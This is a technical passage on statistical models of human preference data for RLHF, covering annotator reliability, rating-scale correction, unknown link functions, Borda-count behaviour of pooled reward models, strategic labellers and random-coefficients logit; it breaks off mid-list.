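Some annotators take more care than others, or know more about the subject. The usual way to model this is to give each annotator j a reliability βⱼ that multiplies the difference in reward:

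P(annotator j chooses y₁) = σ(βⱼ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))).

When two responses differ in reward by 1, an annotator with β = 2 chooses the better one 88% of the time, and an annotator with β = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random. The parameter β is the inverse of the noise scale b from the random utility model, with a separate value for each annotator.

An annotator with a low β makes fewer errors as the reward difference grows, but one who slips still gets easy questions wrong about as often as the slip rate. For a reward difference of 1, an annotator with β = 0.5 and one with β = 1 who reverses 20% of labels look almost the same, choosing the better response 62% and 64% of the time. For a difference of 5, the figures are 92% and 80%.

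The model's parameters can be interpreted only after the developer fixes their scale and sign. Doubling every β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1. Reversing the sign of every β and every reward also leaves them unchanged. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) points out that a policy trained on the reversed reward would learn to produce the worst responses. The developer can fix the sign by assuming that annotators are right more often than wrong on average, or by relying on one trusted annotator.

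The annotators' work must also overlap. Suppose one annotator judges only emails and picks the politer version 88% of the time, while another judges only factual answers and picks the more accurate version 62% of the time. The second annotator may be less reliable, or the difference in accuracy may matter less than the difference in politeness. If both judged the same emails, the ratio of their log-odds would equal the ratio of their reliabilities. Annotators don't all have to judge the same pairs, but a chain of shared comparisons has to connect them. Shared features can also connect them if the reward gives a feature the same weight in everyone's comparisons.

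In 1979, long before RLHF, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of several observers, such as doctors assessing the same patients, when nobody knows the right answers. Their model gives each observer a table of the probabilities of reporting each category, given the true one. The method alternates between estimating the true answers from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those answers. With two categories and equal error rates in both directions, each annotator's table reduces to a single slip rate.

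We can calculate observers' accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of cases, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. If their errors are independent, twice a pair's agreement rate minus one equals the product of the pair's values of c, where c is twice an observer's accuracy minus one. The three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so A's c is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32/0.24, or 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so we again have to assume that the observers are mostly right.

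This calculation assumes that errors are independent. It also requires several people to label the same case, although the reliability model for rewards can partly make up for single labels by using shared features.

The estimated reliabilities change how much each label counts. A label from annotator j contributes βⱼ²p(1 − p) of Fisher information about the reward difference. On a close pair, a label from someone with β = 2 gives as much information as 16 labels from someone with β = 0.5. Weighting labels this way improves the estimate considerably if β measures care, but it also greatly reduces the influence of annotators with a low estimated β.

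A single score per person may still be too crude. Liu and colleagues note that an annotator can be reliable on some types of prompts and unreliable on others, and they describe models in which β varies with the type of prompt. These models need either a convention for each type or features shared between types. Otherwise, varying reliability, like varying attention, is impossible to separate from differences in the reward.

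Other models in their survey predict β from the annotator's background. This helps with annotators who have labelled only a few pairs, because the model can also use labels from people with similar backgrounds. But a background variable such as education could reflect differences in values as well as expertise.

### Raters who use a scale differently

PRISM participants also rated responses from 0 to 100, and some of them used the scale more generously or more widely than others. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after fitting a pooled reward model. For each rater j, the method fits a line

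rating = aⱼ · r(x, y) + bⱼ + error,

where the slope aⱼ is the number of rating points that the rater gives for one unit of reward, and the offset bⱼ is their rating for a response with zero reward.

With only a few ratings, a separate line for each person is very noisy. Raj therefore pulls each estimate towards the population average, giving the rater's own estimate the weight

ω = τₐ²/(τₐ² + Vⱼ),

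where τₐ² is the variance of the true slopes across raters and Vⱼ is the sampling variance of this rater's slope. The offset has a similar weight. This is called empirical Bayes shrinkage. For the PRISM raters with the least data, Vⱼ is about four times τₐ², so their own slopes get a weight of only about 0.2.

Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants, each with at least six ratings, using a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B. Fitting one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.52 points on held-out ratings. Fitting a separate line for each participant reduced the error to 23.73, and shrinkage reduced it to 23.33, an improvement of 8.58% over the single line. On PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of harmfulness, the improvement was 9.66%.

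Random splits probably overstate the method's improvement somewhat. The improvement on PRISM was 7.55% when Raj predicted each person's later ratings from their earlier ones, and 5.88% when the test ratings came from a conversation not used in the fit. Shrinkage began to beat the single line at about five ratings per person, while separate lines needed 20. Shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters.

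On PRISM, PEBS improves predictions of people's ratings but not of which response they prefer. Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which cancel when the same person compares two responses. Correcting only the offsets improved predictions by 7.46%, while correcting only the slopes improved them by 0.74%. Nearly all the corrected slopes are positive, so they almost always leave the order of responses unchanged. The model ranked 68.34% of pairs correctly both before and after correction.

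Raj also tested whether six background characteristics, including age, region and political orientation, predicted people's slopes and offsets. Only the relationship between gender and the offset held up, and it explained 1.8% of the variation. This is a reason not to assign reliability by demographic group, at least on PRISM. Raj did find that differences between raters, rather than noise in their ratings, account for most of the spread in slopes. But a low slope could come from habitual carelessness, using only part of the scale, or caring about things the reward model leaves out.

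### An unknown link function

A statistician can estimate the curve instead of choosing a better one than the logistic. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *DPO Unchained* that developers can combine a broad class of losses with a broad family of models of human choice, so DPO-style training does not commit them to the Bradley-Terry model. The family includes models in which people can decline to choose, which the Bradley-Terry model rules out because its two probabilities always sum to one. The proof does not determine which curve describes the annotators.

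Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = F(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where F is an unknown function that never decreases. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and responses affect the choice only through one number, the difference in reward. The Thurstone model fits this form, and so does the slip model with a constant e over any limited range of rewards.

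A single link function F can also account for annotators who differ in reliability. If the developer assigns annotators to pairs at random, the probability that a random annotator chooses y₁ is the average of σ(βⱼd) over annotators. When no β is negative, this average rises with d, so it is a single link function. For example, if half the annotators have β = 2 and half have β = 0.5, reward differences of 1 and 5 give probabilities of 0.75 and 0.96. A logistic fit would estimate these differences as 1.11 and 3.23, a ratio of about 2.9 instead of 5. Estimating F rather than assuming it is logistic corrects this, even if the developer hasn't recorded who made each choice.

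Even if F is unknown, preference data can determine more than the order of the rewards, because the sizes of the differences have to add up. If responses A, B and C have true rewards 2, 1 and 0, annotators prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C. The two differences must therefore be equal for any strictly increasing F. This rules out the distorted rewards 2, 1.9 and 0, which have the same order. With enough variety in the comparisons, this argument determines all the differences up to a common scale. It requires prompts with at least three possible responses, any two of which could appear together in the data.

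The unknown scale does not affect the policy because Kallus fixes how far the policy may move from the reference policy, measured by a divergence such as KL, instead of fixing τ. Doubling all the rewards then doubles the τ needed to meet this limit, and the policy stays the same. The constant for each prompt cancels as before. Unlimited comparisons can therefore determine the best policy within the limit, even though F is not known in advance and the scale of the reward remains unknown.

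Kallus gives three ways to train the policy:

- **PSPO** alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing curve to the labels and adjusting the policy to that curve. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate.
- **OSPO** estimates the curve by smoothing the labels against the policy's implied reward differences. Errors in the curve have only a second-order effect on the policy.
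- **RSPO** compares pairs with other pairs. If annotators chose the first response in one pair and rejected it in another, the policy's implied reward difference should be larger in the first pair.

For simple classes of policies, the error bounds for OSPO and RSPO shrink at about n^(−1/2), the usual rate for a model with a few parameters. For one richer class, OSPO's bound shrinks at about n^(−1/4) and RSPO's at about n^(−1/12), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data for OSPO and 4,096 times as much for RSPO. These guarantees assume that the best policy belongs to the class the developer is searching.

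Kallus tested the methods on simulated choices with a link that became flatter around zero, as if people had trouble telling similar responses apart. With 1,000 comparisons and ten possible responses, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got worse as the link departed from that shape, and OSPO did best throughout. A small experiment with Qwen3-0.6B and 5,000 prompts gave a similar pattern, but OSPO and PSPO were less stable. Its preferences came from a reward model, so it shows that a wrong link can harm training but doesn't measure how far people's choices depart from the logistic link.

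The method still requires one link for all comparisons. If annotators pay less attention to some prompts, or if specialists label only the medical questions, the link varies with the prompt and the argument about equal differences fails.

### Doubly robust preference optimization

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate the probability that a response from a new policy beats one from the reference policy, which they call the total preference, rather than the reward. One obvious way to do this is to fit a model of people's preferences and use it to predict this probability. Another is to reweight the actual labels, giving a response more weight if the new policy is more likely to generate it than the reference policy was.

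The doubly robust estimator takes the model's prediction and adds a reweighted average of the model's errors on the actual labels. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B equally often, annotators choose A over B 73% of the time, and the new policy always writes A. Half the time the new policy's A is compared with another A and wins with probability 0.5, and half the time it is compared with B and wins with probability 0.73, so the new policy's total preference is 0.615. A bad preference model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to every comparison predicts a total preference of 0.5. The labels favour A over B by 0.23 more than that model predicts, and the reweighted errors add 0.115, so the estimate is exactly 0.615.

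If the preference model is right, its errors average zero, so wrong weights add no bias. If the reference policy is right, the weights are right, so the correction removes the preference model's bias. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) traces this idea to work on estimating causal effects. When neither is exactly right, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of 10% contribute a bias on the order of 1%.

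Xu and colleagues checked this on generated film reviews, where they knew the true total preference was 0.681. The estimator improved with more data when either part was right, but hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were wrong. They also used the estimator to train policies, in a method they call DRPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, DRPO won 65% of comparisons against the noise-corrected version of DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. On helpfulness dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model did about as well as ordinary DPO.

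The guarantee requires that the new policy does not generate responses that the reference policy almost never generated. Otherwise a few labels get very large weights, which Xu and colleagues clip. The estimator also does not correct the labels for annotator error. Slips at a constant rate e turn a total preference of P into e + (1 − 2e)P, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but slips that are more common on some prompts than on others can change it.

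### Red buses and blue buses

Logistic choice models have another well-known weakness when people choose from more than two options. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. The city then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The logistic model keeps the ratio between car and red bus at one to one, so it predicts a probability of one third for each option. But the commuter would probably still take the car half the time and split the other half between the buses.

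This prediction depends on the assumption that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from giving each option its own independent random term. But the terms for the two buses are not independent, because a commuter who feels like taking a bus today feels that way about both colours.

The problem can reverse a reward model's ranking if annotators pick the best of several responses. Suppose each choice offers one car and three buses of different colours, and 60% of people prefer any bus to the car. Each bus is chosen 20% of the time and the car 40%, so a logistic fit gives the car a reward 0.69 higher than each bus, although most people prefer a bus. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) find a reversal of this kind with four-way choices, but they find that the flaw is not pronounced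 when standard reward models learn from pairs.

Pairwise comparisons avoid vote splitting because there is no third option, but similar responses can still distort the model's predictions. Suppose the blue bus is slightly cheaper, so 99% of people choose it over the red one, while the car and the red bus still split people evenly. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that the blue bus will beat the car 99% of the time, even though a tiny discount would probably change few drivers' minds. A corrected typo could have the same effect in a preference dataset. Almost everyone prefers the corrected version to the original, but the correction would change few people's choice between that response and a completely different one. Estimating F does not help, because the amount of noise depends on how similar the two responses are.

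Social choice theory uses the same name for the condition that adding a third option should not change a group's ranking of the first two. Pairwise data do not prevent violations of this condition. In a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), adding comparisons with a third response reversed which of the first two the RLHF policy preferred.

### Consistent minorities

The main objection to reliability scores is that annotators can get low scores for having different values rather than for being careless. Suppose responses differ by one unit in both accuracy and politeness. Most annotators give both features a weight of 1. A minority weight accuracy the same but give politeness a weight of −1, because they see polite phrases as padding.

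When one response is both more accurate and more polite, the majority chooses it 88% of the time, and the minority splits evenly because the two features cancel. When one response is more accurate and the other more polite, the majority splits evenly and the minority chooses the accurate one 88% of the time. If the shared reward is the majority's, the reliability model predicts an even split on the second kind of pair for every value of β, so only the first kind can affect the minority's β. The minority splits evenly on those pairs, so its best-fitting β is zero, even though its members follow their own values as consistently as the majority does.

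Their labels then contribute nothing to the reward, which moves closer to the majority's and seems to confirm the low score. If β can be negative, the model treats the choices of annotators who always disagree with the majority as evidence for the opposite response. This is useful against saboteurs, but if the 27 people who preferred the blunt email did so sincerely, the model would treat their choices as 27 more votes for the polite one.

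Defenders of reliability scores can reply that some questions have right answers. An annotator who keeps choosing "Jacob Zuma" should have less influence on questions about current presidents, even if many others make the same mistake. A developer can measure reliability on questions with known answers instead of by agreement with the majority. This avoids penalising people for unusual values, but a score from factual questions may not carry over to judgements of tone, since reliability varies by type of prompt.

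The pattern of disagreement can also help distinguish the minority from careless annotators. Careless annotators make unrelated errors, whereas members of the minority agree with each other on the pairs where accuracy and politeness conflict. A developer who looks for this agreement before discounting anyone may find that the model needs random coefficients, which let the weights on features vary between people. Repeat labels can help too, because a careless annotator is less likely to give the same answer twice. Both checks need data that many preference datasets lack.

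A more cautious option is to limit how much a score can affect anyone. PEBS adjusts only the predicted ratings, not the reward model, so nobody's comparisons lose weight. But shrinkage pulls estimates for people with the fewest ratings most strongly towards the average. Raj warns that if those people come disproportionately from under-represented groups, the method will hide real differences, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters separately.

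## What a pooled reward model estimates when people differ

When annotators want different things, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to their pooled comparisons still gives every response a reward. This reward generally reflects something closer to a vote count than to average utility, which is the average of how much each person values the response. Vote counts and average utility can favour different responses.

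### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the most obvious example, since reward models are usually fitted without regard to who made each choice. The date can also be hidden context if people's answers depend on it, and so can the random errors in Thurstone's model.

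The instructions to annotators are another example. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The prompt often indicates which criterion was used, because most prompts in the harmlessness half are attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested ordinary reward models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into helping with something harmful. Their proposed remedy is to predict a spread of rewards for each response.

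A reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. On ordinary prompts, the combined model scored the more helpful response higher 68.2% of the time, not far below the helpfulness model's 72.6%. A developer who checked only the combined model's accuracy on helpfulness would probably have missed the problem.

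### A student grant

Hidden context can also reverse which response looks better. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families.

Suppose mentioning the grant lowers utility by 1 unit for the 80% of users who are not eligible and have to read past it, and raises it by 10 units for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if all users choose the answer they prefer, only 20% choose the one that mentions the grant, so mentioning it changes the fitted reward by log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Raising the gain from 10 units to 1,000 would not change the fit, because the users who benefit already choose that answer every time.

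With a weak penalty of τ = 0.1, a policy that initially mentioned the grant in half of its responses would end up mentioning it in about one in a million.

Random error in people's choices does not necessarily solve this. If each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, the share who choose the answer with the grant is 0.8σ(−1) + 0.2σ(10), or about 41.5%, still a minority. But if the noise is ten times larger, the share becomes 0.8σ(−0.1) + 0.2σ(1), or 52.6%, and the pooled reward favours that answer.

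Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, point out that when many people each answer once, the data identify the average of σ(L), where L is a person's utility difference, and not the average of L. The two can disagree because of the shape of the logistic curve σ. For small differences the curve is almost straight, so the average of σ(L) is usually above 1/2 when the average of L is positive and below 1/2 when it is negative. For large differences the curve is almost flat, so a difference of 10 raises the average of σ(L) hardly more than a difference of 5.

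### The Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled reward depends on how each response does against all the others. Let p(a, c) be the share of choices between responses a and c that favour a. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, c) over the other responses c. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed the equivalent voting rule in the 18th century.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda counts. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

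- The developer has unlimited data.
- Every pair from a finite set of responses is equally likely to appear in a comparison.
- The reward function can give each response any score, independently of the others.

It assumes nothing about how individuals choose, so it applies whether disagreement comes from noise or from lasting differences.

The proof uses the fact that at the best fit, a small change in any one reward leaves the log-likelihood unchanged to first order. For response a, this condition is

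Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over the other responses c. The left side is the number of wins that the model predicts for a if it meets each of the others once, and the right side is the number it actually gets on average. Now add one half to both sides, as if a also met itself and tied. The left side becomes W(r(a)), where W(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all the responses, including a. This function W is the same for every response, and it always increases with t. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward.

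Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this short version of the proof. They trace the equation for predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo, with later rediscoveries by Bradley and Terry and by Ford, all of whom assumed the Bradley-Terry model was true. The newer point is that the ranking follows even when the model is false. If no finite best fit exists, Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared rewards, and the theorem still holds.

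Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of comparisons against each of B and C, for a Borda count of 0.60. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for a Borda count of 0.70. C's Borda count is 0.20. The fit therefore puts B first, with rewards of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C.

| Comparison | Actual share choosing the first | Share predicted by the fit |
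|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts the right total number of wins for each response, but its prediction for every pair is wrong. It even predicts that most people prefer B to A, when most prefer A. Without C in the data, the fit would give A a higher reward than B, by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

B may be the right winner, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability, which helps responses that are compromises but can also favour bland responses over distinctive ones.

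Whether B is better on average depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose A is worth 10 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while B is worth 3 and C is worth 2 to everyone. A's average utility is then 6, twice B's. If A is instead worth only 4 to the majority, its average is 2.4 and B is the best response. People rank the responses the same way in both cases, so the comparisons are also the same.

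Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people choose consistently, the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles across people. Someone who badly needs a response and someone who only slightly prefers it to the rest can therefore have the same influence. This hurts the low-income students in the grant example. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and percentiles limit those people's influence.

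### The effect of which responses are in the data

Real datasets do not contain every pair equally often. If the developer draws responses from some distribution, the same proof works with a weighted Borda count, which is a response's probability of beating a random draw from that distribution. In the three-response example, if A and B are equally common, B gets the highest reward only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. Below a fifth, A gets the highest reward, even though people's preferences are the same.

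Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With unlimited data, DPO gives the largest increases in probability, relative to the reference policy, to the responses with the highest weighted Borda counts.

In one of their examples, two equally large groups choose between three responses according to Bradley-Terry models. The first group's utilities are 6, 1 and 4, and the second group's are 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average, at 5. DPO favours the second response when the third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but favours the first, whose average utility is 4.5, when that share rises to 4%. Such a small change is enough because people choose the second response over the first only 50.2% of the time. Near the switch, the two responses have almost equal rewards, so a policy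 trained with a moderate penalty would hardly change.

To see how common such reversals are, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer, then calculated Borda counts under different sampling distributions. Some distribution changed the order from the one under uniform sampling for 306 questions (20%), and changed the first choice for 136 of them. In half of the cases where the order could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between answers was enough. These figures rest on an assumed choice model rather than actual pairwise comparisons. They suggest that the order is often stable, but that real differences in opinion can be large enough to make it depend on sampling.

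In RLHF, language models usually write the responses that people compare, so the weights depend on what those models tend to write. Halpern and colleagues are particularly concerned about near-duplicates. If a model often produces answer C in slightly different words, C takes up a larger share of the comparisons, and B gains relative to A. They describe a correction by Procaccia and co-workers that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer then has to decide how to measure similarity, which is easy for two paraphrases but not for two different arguments with the same conclusion.

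### The closest Bradley-Terry model

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, separate what the data contain from what the Bradley-Terry model adds. They define the conditional preference distribution as the probability, for each prompt and pair of responses in the dataset, that a choice favours one response over the other. Unlimited comparisons would determine this distribution, which exists whether or not any reward function could have produced it.

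If no Bradley-Terry reward reproduces these probabilities, the fit converges to the reward that minimizes

E[KL(p(y, y′ | x) ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))],

where p(y, y′ | x) is the true probability of choosing y over y′, KL compares the true and predicted odds of a single choice, and the average is over prompts and pairs as often as they occur in the data. A pair that occurs twice as often therefore counts twice as much. The 42%, 78% and 82% in the table are the closest that any Bradley-Terry model can come to 60%, 60% and 100% when the three pairs are equally common.

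Pukdee and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They changed the choice probabilities so that no reward could reproduce them, but kept the closest reward the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the estimated reward had a typical error of 0.07, compared with 0.10 when the Bradley-Terry model was true. But the predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8. So a reward model can converge as quickly as usual to a reward that predicts people's choices badly.

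Pukdee and colleagues also identify a kind of dataset for which the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from two distributions, a reward equal to the log ratio of the chosen distribution to the rejected one reproduces the preference probabilities exactly. Developers can arrange this by generating good and bad responses separately. The model is less likely to hold when someone makes the chosen response by editing the rejected one, for example by correcting a typo. Pukdee and colleagues add that testing for independence may be difficult with data as complex as text.

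The closest reward also depends on which reward functions the developer allows. Suppose every response can have its own score and each person's ranking is consistent. If everyone prefers y to y′, the fitted reward always scores y higher, because y does at least as well as y′ against any third response and so has the higher Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues, citing work by Ge and co-workers, report that this guarantee can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Suppose the reward is proportional to length, and everyone ranks a 300-word answer first, a 100-word answer second and a 200-word answer last. The longer answer wins two of the three comparisons, so the fitted reward increases with length. It therefore scores the 200-word answer above the 100-word one, although everyone prefers the 100-word answer. A network that also learns its features has more freedom to fit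 all three comparisons, but Halpern and colleagues note that later work extends the failure to richer families of reward functions.

### When the order matches average utility

The pooled reward sometimes ranks responses correctly. Each person's utility for a response can be written as the population average plus a deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility if these deviations are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. The proof also requires a mild condition that rules out a gap around zero in the distribution of differences between deviations.

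This is because the responses' utilities then have the same spread, and a higher average only shifts them upwards. A response with a higher average beats any third response at least as often as one with a lower average does, and it wins more than half of the comparisons between the two, so its Borda count is higher.

Independent errors of judgement could plausibly meet this condition, but lasting differences in values often will not. In the grant example, mentioning the grant produces deviations of 8.8 for the low-income students and −2.2 for everyone else, while leaving it out produces none. A person's general preference for short answers would also make their deviations dependent.

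### Why anonymous comparisons cannot recover average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no fitting method can always rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Their proof uses two populations choosing between a and b. In the first, half the people gain 3 units of utility from b over a and half lose 1, so b is better by 1 unit on average. In the second, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so b is worse by 1 unit on average. If people always choose what they prefer, both populations split evenly, so any method must give the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for at least one of them.

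The result holds even when people's choices are noisy enough to carry information about how strongly they feel, which perfectly consistent choices never do. Under Bradley-Terry noise, someone with a large utility difference makes fewer mistakes than someone with a small one, but anonymous data mix these people together. If its members follow Bradley-Terry models, the population in the grant example chooses the answer with the grant 41.5% of the time. A population in which everyone loses 0.34 units from the grant would do the same, although average utility rises by 1.2 in the first population and falls in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to any continuous model of individual choice that applies to everyone. Halpern and colleagues' analysis, however, leaves an exception for a linear link function, under which average choice probabilities determine average utility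 differences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, similarly find that anonymous forced choices identify only the average direction of preference.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can cost. They put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose with probability σ(βd), where d is the utility difference and a larger β means more consistent choices. For any method that sees one comparison per person, there are populations in which the best policy has at least

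(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

times the average utility of the policy that the method produces. This ratio is 1.08 when β = 1 and 5.0 when β = 10. Greater consistency makes the worst case worse because people's mistakes are the only evidence of how strongly they feel.

A pooled reward model does worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, its worst-case ratio is close to β or higher when β is large, and at most a constant multiple of β². When the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy, the ratio can grow exponentially with β. These are worst cases over all possible populations, and Gölz and colleagues do not estimate the loss for a real one.

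Knowing who made each choice gives more information about individual utilities, especially if the same person compares the same pair several times. Someone who picks the same response 99 times out of 100 probably has a larger utility difference than someone who picks it 60 times. Aiyer and Shao ask how many repeats are needed to rank language models by average utility when the smallest gap between two averages is Δ. Estimating each person's utility difference within known bounds and averaging the estimates can take a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ², because the estimates are biased. With better methods, the number grows only in proportion to log(1/Δ), and Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

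Their result requires a known noise level and independent repeated answers, but the answers are unlikely to be independent if people remember their earlier choice. Repeats are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao note that a Chatbot Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and most of those votes were not repeats of the same comparison. If people are perfectly consistent, even unlimited repeats cannot show how strong their preferences are.

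### The incentive to misreport

All of this assumes that annotators answer honestly, but the Borda count can give them a reason not to. In the three-response example, 60% of people prefer A, but B gets the highest reward because everyone chooses B over C. If just over a third of the people who prefer A falsely choose C over B, while still answering honestly about A, B's Borda count falls below A's 0.60 and A gets the highest reward.

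To do this deliberately, people need a rough idea of how others will choose and which responses will appear. Hired annotators who judge a few assigned pairs rarely know this. An organized group of users who supply comparisons through a product might know more, especially on political topics where opinions are easy to predict.

Methods designed for diverse preferences can have the same weakness. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that labellers can gain by misreporting under two of them, MaxMin-RLHF and Pessimistic Social Welfare. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic labeller can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes one proposed defence, the Median-of-MLEs, as approximately strategyproof, meaning that labellers can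 gain little by misreporting.

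## The case for modelling the spread of preferences

Economists who study consumer choice usually estimate how preferences are distributed across the population, rather than fitting one shared reward. A developer with such an estimate could calculate average utility, the share of people who prefer a response, or the reward of a particular minority, and decide afterwards which to use.

### Random coefficients

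In the linear reward η·φ(x, y), everyone shares the same weights η. The random-coefficients logit, or mixed logit, gives each person their own η and describes the population by a density f(η). A person with weights η still chooses by the logistic formula, so the share of people who choose y₁ from the responses y₁, …, yₙ is

P(y₁ | x) = ∫ [exp(η·φ(x, y₁)) / Σᵢ exp(η·φ(x, yᵢ))] f(η) dη.

If everyone has the same η and there are two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

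*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) traces the model to two 1980 studies of the American car market, one about fuel economy standards and the other about smaller cars. Economists have since applied it to travel, health care and environmental policy. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that, under mild conditions, the model can approximate any random utility model as closely as desired.

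The model also deals with the red and blue buses. Suppose half of commuters put a weight of 5 on travelling by bus and the other half a weight of −5. Commuters then split evenly between the car and the red bus. When the city adds the blue bus, the car keeps 49.5% of commuters and each bus gets about 25%, because the new bus takes its passengers almost entirely from the old one. If every commuter had been indifferent, the car's share would have fallen from a half to a third. Divided and indifferent commuters therefore produce the same shares with two options but different shares with three.

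### One choice between two responses

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that one binary choice per person does not identify f. Suppose half the population has weights η and the other half has −η. If the features of two responses differ by Δ, the share of people who choose the first is

½σ(η·Δ) + ½σ(−η·Δ) = ½,

because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). This is true for every η and every pair of responses.

For example, suppose the only feature is formality, and half the population gives it a weight of +2 and half a weight of −2. When one response is one unit more formal than the other, 88% of the first group and 12% of the second choose it. When it is two units more formal, 98% and 2% do. The average is 50% in both cases, as it would be if nobody cared about formality, so we can't distinguish this population from an indifferent one however many such comparisons we collect.

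Unequal groups cause the same problem. If 70% of people have a weight of +2 and 30% have −2, the minority cancels out an equal number of people in the majority. The comparisons look as if 40% had a weight of +2 and 60% were indifferent, or as if everyone had a weight of +2 but reversed 30% of their labels by mistake. In all three populations, the share choosing the more formal response is 0.3 + 0.4σ(2Δ).

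Pairs do contain some information about f. For small Δ, the logistic curve is nearly straight and the share is about ½ + E[η]·Δ/4, so pairs determine the average weight if the features can differ by small enough amounts. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results for average utility, because those results let each person have any utility for each response, whereas under a linear reward all of a person's utilities depend on the same weights. Pairs cannot determine how many people want opposite things, because opposing preferences cancel out. But if everyone's weight on formality has the same known sign, there is no such cancellation, and pairs can determine the whole distribution, provided that extreme weights are rare enough.

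### Three responses

Now suppose people choose the best of three responses, whose formality is 1, 0 and −1.

| Population | Formality 1 | Formality 0 | Formality −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half +2, half −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 70% +2, 30% −2 | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| 40% +2, 60% indifferent | 55% | 25% | 21% |

People who care about formality are less likely to choose the middle response, whichever way they lean. Someone with weight η chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^η + e^(−η)), which is the same for η and −η, so people with opposite tastes no longer cancel out.

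Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, prove the general result without assuming any particular shape for f. Chidambaram and colleagues restate their theorem with four conditions:

- People choose from at least three responses.
- Each response's features vary over an open set that contains zero, so they can take any small value in any direction.
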